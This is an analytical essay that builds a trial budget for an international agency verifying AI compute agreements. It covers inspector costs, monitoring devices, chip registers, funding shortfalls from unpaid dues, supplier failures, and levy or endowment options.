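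Oxford University's 2025 report on verifying AI agreements is mainly about whether states could check each other's compliance. The methods states chose would determine much of the cost. Devices that report on chips remotely would need replacing every few years, as the test-ban network's sensors do, and visits to data centres would require a permanent staff like the IAEA's.

*An IAEA for AI* (2026), an open letter to two Anthropic staff members, is unusual in starting with who would pay. It calls on Anthropic to provide about $1 billion. An escrow account would hold the money until an agreed number of other contributors had joined, so that Anthropic would not bear the cost alone. Developers would then have to contribute if they wanted to be recognized as legitimate builders of advanced AI.

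The escrow condition is a sensible way to get several rivals to pay at the same time. The letter is much less clear about what happens afterwards because it gives no figure for the agency's yearly costs. A billion dollars would fund an organisation with the CTBTO's 2026 budget for about seven years. If the agency invested the money and spent only a 3 per cent real return, it would have $30 million a year.

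The letter argues for the IAEA's form partly because an agency with its own statute is not subject to a Security Council veto. Such a statute would have protected the North Korea panel, but the IAEA's cash crisis arose without any veto. The IAEA's two largest payers, the United States and China, would also have many of the data centres that an AI agency would need to inspect. If that agency divided its dues among members in a similar way, either government could slow inspections of its own companies by paying late. Contributions from developers would reduce that risk only if the companies paid the agency directly, since a government that collected the money first could also withhold it.

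## A trial budget for a body that monitors large computing projects

An agency that kept inspectors at 100 large data centres might cost about $200 million a year. That figure rests on assumptions, because researchers have written far more about how to monitor computing projects than about what monitoring would cost. But even a rough budget can show how much the agency would lose in a cash crisis like the IAEA's, and how large a levy or endowment it would need to avoid one.

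### What the body would pay for every year

The body would need a register of advanced chips and their locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leaves. It favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such a register to the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives from states. Operators would report every chip, server and piece of networking equipment in a building, and the body would keep the reports confidential. Staff would have to keep updating the register as chips break or are moved.

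A count of chips doesn't show what the operator uses them for. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, can help show this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway with taps on the link between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes power sensors and security features built into the chips.

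Because these devices would sit in the operator's building, they have to be tamper-evident, meaning that opening or altering one leaves traces, and someone has to keep checking for those traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers this a more suitable standard than tamper-proof equipment and compares it to the IAEA's approach.

The body would also need a secure place to analyse what the devices record, since the data may include trade secrets or military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how it could work. While the operator's computers run, they produce codes that don't reveal the data but can later show whether they have been changed. The operator then brings the data to the neutral centre, which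 checks them against the codes, runs an agreed test and releases only the result.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring its own computers, repeat some of the operator's work and compare the answers. It recommends checking a random sample to keep costs down. If 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the body can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the records are false, whether the site produced a million or a billion. The cost of analysis could therefore grow much more slowly than the amount of computing.

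Following up alarms may cost more. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. If a site ran 1,000 jobs a day and the software misjudged 5 per cent of them, staff would have to sort out 50 mistakes a day. An operator with something to hide could try to cause more mistakes.

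Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option that needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors could check that groups of, say, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. The operator could still use the chips to answer users' questions but could not use them efficiently in a large training run. This would move some of the cost from analysis to physical inspection.

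None of this finds undeclared data centres. To find them, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. Krawec also recommends a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping information. This should be cheap, because each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining a similar system at the IAEA.

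Visiting a suspicious site is harder, especially if its government objects. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that unusual readings should trigger inspections automatically, because states have historically avoided demanding inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. Automatic inspections would make the travel budget harder to predict, and a body short of money would be tempted to raise the threshold for triggering them.

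### The few published prices

*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gives one of the few official figures for related work. The bill would make exporters add safeguards, which could include location trackers or on-site audits, to the supply chain for AI chips. CBO expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. These staff would write rules, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters, so the estimate is a better guide to salaries than to the cost of inspecting data centres.

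In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of equipment to tap a data centre's outside links would be less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site. Tapping the links between chips is harder because they carry much more data.

For a 100-megawatt American data centre, 0.01 per cent would be about $1 million. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative site of that size more than $500 million, or more than 5 per cent of its total value, which implies a total value of roughly $10 billion. The conversion is loose because Carnegie measures value over the site's whole life, not the cost of building it.

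American legislators may not have had reliable cost figures for chip security either. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would order an analysis of the potential costs.

### The trial budget

Every figure in this table is an assumption. The last four items make up a central office that costs $60 million a year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
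| Inspectors | Four at each of 100 sites, at $250,000 each | $100 million |
| Devices at sites | $1.5 million per site, replaced every five years | $30 million |
| Secure analysis equipment | $50 million, replaced every five years | $10 million |
| Chip register | Staff and software | $10 million |
| Secure analysis | Staff, electricity and maintenance | $20 million |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Analysts, data and short-notice visits | $15 million |
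| Management | Administration, lawyers and training | $15 million |
| **Total** | | **$200 million** |

The number of sites is the most uncertain assumption. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters, so 100 sites might be enough. But Harack and colleagues assume that a developer could spread training across several smaller data centres, so the body would have to check those too. Under the same assumptions about costs, inspectors and devices for 1,000 sites would cost $1.3 billion a year. A body with that many sites would almost certainly have to replace most of its resident inspectors with occasional visits.

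The allowance of $250,000 per inspector would cover CBO's figure for American officials and leave only $10,000 for travel and other expenses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. If the body had to spend $500,000 per inspector, its total budget would rise to $300 million.

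Four inspectors cannot keep one person on site at all times. If each works about 1,700 hours a year, together they can cover at most 6,800 of the year's 8,760 hours. Cameras and taps would have to cover the remaining 1,960, and more if the inspectors' shifts overlapped.

For 13 years, the United States kept 30 inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they checked every truck that left. Keeping 30 inspectors at each of 100 data centres would cost $750 million a year. The IAEA relies much more on visits and remote equipment, and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. The trial budget comes to $2 million per site, about 16 times what the IAEA could spend on safeguards per facility or location in 2022. To save money, governments would probably cut the resident inspectors first.

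### Twice as many sites on the same budget

Suppose members freeze the budget at $200 million, prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the number of sites grows by 15 per cent a year. After five years the body would have about 201 sites to monitor, and its budget would buy what $173 million buys at the start. Real funding per site would fall by 57 per cent, from $2 million to about $858,000, whereas inflation alone would reduce it by 14 per cent.

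If the body kept its 400 inspectors and raised their pay in line with prices, each site would have two inspectors in the fifth year instead of four, and the inspectors would cost $116 million. That would leave $84 million for equipment and the central office, which would also cost $116 million even without any new sites.

New sites would also use up the money for replacing equipment. The 101 sites added over five years would need about $152 million of devices before inflation. By then the body would have set aside $150 million to replace the devices at the original 100 sites. It could not do both with that money, and it would probably equip the new sites first, because a site with no devices is harder to explain than one with old devices. The test-ban network built up its backlog in a similar way, by adding stations while the early ones aged.

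Members could avoid this by linking the budget to prices and the number of sites. If the central office and analysis equipment did not have to grow, the body would need about $384 million in the fifth year. Governments that had agreed to $200 million might not accept a rule that nearly doubled the budget.

### When two large members don't pay

If the agency shared its costs as the IAEA does, the United States and China might together owe 45 per cent of the budget, or $90 million a year. If both stopped paying, the agency would be short $7.5 million a month, and a reserve of two months' spending, or $33 million, would cover that for about 4.4 months.

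If the other members paid in January and the body spent at a steady rate, their payments and the reserve would last until about 18 September. The body would then be $57 million short for the rest of the year.

If managers knew in January that the money was not coming, they could cut spending by 28 per cent and stay open all year. They would probably postpone the $40 million for equipment first, and would then have to save another $17 million, the cost of 67 inspectors. But large members often pay late without saying when they will pay, so managers would have to risk either cutting inspections they could have afforded or running out of cash in September.

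In a second year without payment, the reserve would be empty and the body would have $110 million, enough to pay for the inspectors and leave only $10 million for everything else. It would need a reserve of $180 million to get through both years without cuts.

### If the device supplier stops service

A small industry has begun to develop the equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring.

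If one company supplied the devices at all 100 sites and their data passed through its servers, that company could stop the monitoring, as Succorfish did in England. Replacing every device at once would cost $150 million, or five years of savings for that equipment. If two companies each supplied half the sites and one stopped, replacing its devices would cost $75 million and the other half of the sites would keep reporting.

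Finding a replacement would probably take longer than England's ten months, because rival governments would each want to examine the new devices for hidden weaknesses. It would be cheaper for the body to own the designs and require a data format that any contractor could use. Spare devices for 20 sites would cost $30 million. They could cover local failures but would not help much if the supplier's servers were the problem.

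The gap might also be impossible to repair. Succorfish could still hand over its stored tracks, but a data centre's records are only trustworthy if a device produced the matching codes at the time. If the taps were off in March, the body would have to take the operator's word for any March records it supplied later.

Under Cankaya's proposal, both sides would bring their own computers to the analysis. The check depends on comparing the two results, so neither side's computers could serve as a backup for the other's, and the comparison would stop if either side's equipment stopped working.

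These failures can also cause each other. A body that runs out of cash in September may stop paying its supplier, which then cuts off the data, as happened in Kenya.

### If rivals have to renew the mandate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council that governs the agreement. Suppose, as a separate assumption, that both countries had to renew the monitoring body's mandate every year, and that each had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing each time. The body would need nine renewals to last ten years, and its chance of getting them all would be about 40 per cent. With a five-year mandate, it would need only one renewal and would have a 90 per cent chance of getting it, though governments might be more reluctant to approve the longer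 mandate.

Closing the OSCE's mission in Ukraine seems to have cost roughly a quarter of the mission's annual budget. If closing this body cost the same share of its own budget, it would need $50 million, more than its whole reserve.

A lapse of even a few months would also damage the chip register. Cameras show that chips have stayed where inspectors counted them, but only while someone keeps the cameras running and checks the footage. If the mandate lapsed and the cameras went off, returning inspectors would have to recount the chips and trace any that were missing.

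### The size of a levy or an endowment

An endowment that paid the whole $200 million a year would need about $6.7 billion at a 3 per cent real return. If costs grew one percentage point faster than inflation, it would need $10 billion. No endowment could keep up for long if the number of sites grew by 15 per cent a year.

Endowing only the central office, so that the body could restart quickly after a dispute over dues, would take $2 billion.

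A levy on investment would raise the money without a large initial sum. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A levy of 0.0276 per cent on that sum would raise $200 million. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The four companies' total is therefore probably higher now. If it reached $800 billion, a levy of 0.025 per cent would raise the same amount.

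A levy of 0.03 per cent would leave a small surplus in a year like 2026 but quickly fall short if investment dropped.

| Investment | Raised at 0.03% | Compared with $200 million | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | $218 million | $18 million over | 0.028% |
| 30% lower, $508 billion | $152 million | $48 million short | 0.039% |
| 50% lower, $363 billion | $109 million | $91 million short | 0.055% |

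If investment halved, the body would therefore lose about as much as it would in a full year without dues from the United States and China. To get through two years of investment 30 per cent below the 2026 level, it would need about $96 million in reserve. Saving that much from surpluses like the one in the table would take more than five years.

If the body charged for installed capacity instead, and the 100 sites averaged 100 megawatts each, it would need to charge $20,000 per megawatt a year. Each new 100-megawatt site would then bring in $2 million a year, enough to pay for its four inspectors and buy its devices within two years.

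Either charge would have to apply to Chinese companies too. If four American companies paid the whole bill, China could object that its rival's industry was paying the inspectors who visited its data centres.

### Where the comparison is weak

Most of the bodies in the earlier cases had many members, but an agreement on advanced AI might start with only two. If the United States and China each paid half and one stopped, the body would lose $100 million, and only one member would be left to make up the loss. The two-month reserve would cover the shortfall for four months.

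Two governments, however, may not need a shared budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. The two governments could do the same, each paying for its own inspectors in the other's data centres. A government that cut this funding would lose information about its rival while its rival kept watching it. That would give it a much stronger reason to pay than the loss of a vote. Other countries would have to rely on what the two chose to share, so this arrangement would suit a narrow bargain between rivals better than a worldwide rule.

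The companies are also far richer than most of the fishing businesses that pay for monitoring. At $2 million a year, monitoring a 100-megawatt site would cost about as much as a day and a half of delay in opening it, on Carnegie's estimate. Companies would probably care more about whether inspectors held up construction than about the fee. A body with too little money to install its devices on time could therefore cost companies far more in delays than it saved them in fees.

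However, their wealth would make it harder to keep inspectors, because an AI company might offer a data centre inspector several times what the body pays. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives away expertise, and they advise an AI body to learn from this. Longer contracts would help the body keep expertise but would not close the gap in pay. An inspector who hopes to work for a company may also be reluctant to report it.

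The equipment may become obsolete before it wears out. AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while the rules for chemical inspections have changed little since 1997. If the body had to replace its devices every two years instead of every five, equipment costs would rise from $40 million to $100 million a year, bringing the total budget to $260 million.

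Some of that equipment doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for verifying treaties were the least mature. For features built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for them to spread widely enough. A body founded in 2027 might therefore have to wait until between 2032 and 2035 for them. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, and think states could verify compliance with rules for them within a few years if they made a serious effort.

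The trial budget includes no money for this research. In its early years the body would have to rely more on people who count chips and watch doors, so its payroll would be large just when it had to buy its first devices. Those devices would cost $200 million, as much as a full year's budget.

The limits on computing might also be temporary. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which they say could take decades. If members expected the limits to last a fixed number of years, they could set up a smaller fund than a permanent endowment and let the body spend the capital. For a yearly cost C, a real return r and a life of n years, the fund needs C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r. At a 3 per cent return, $200 million a year would take about $1.7 billion for ten years or $3.0 billion for 20, compared with $6.7 billion for a permanent endowment.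 However, the fund could run out while the limits are still needed, and members who want them to end could then refuse to refill it.
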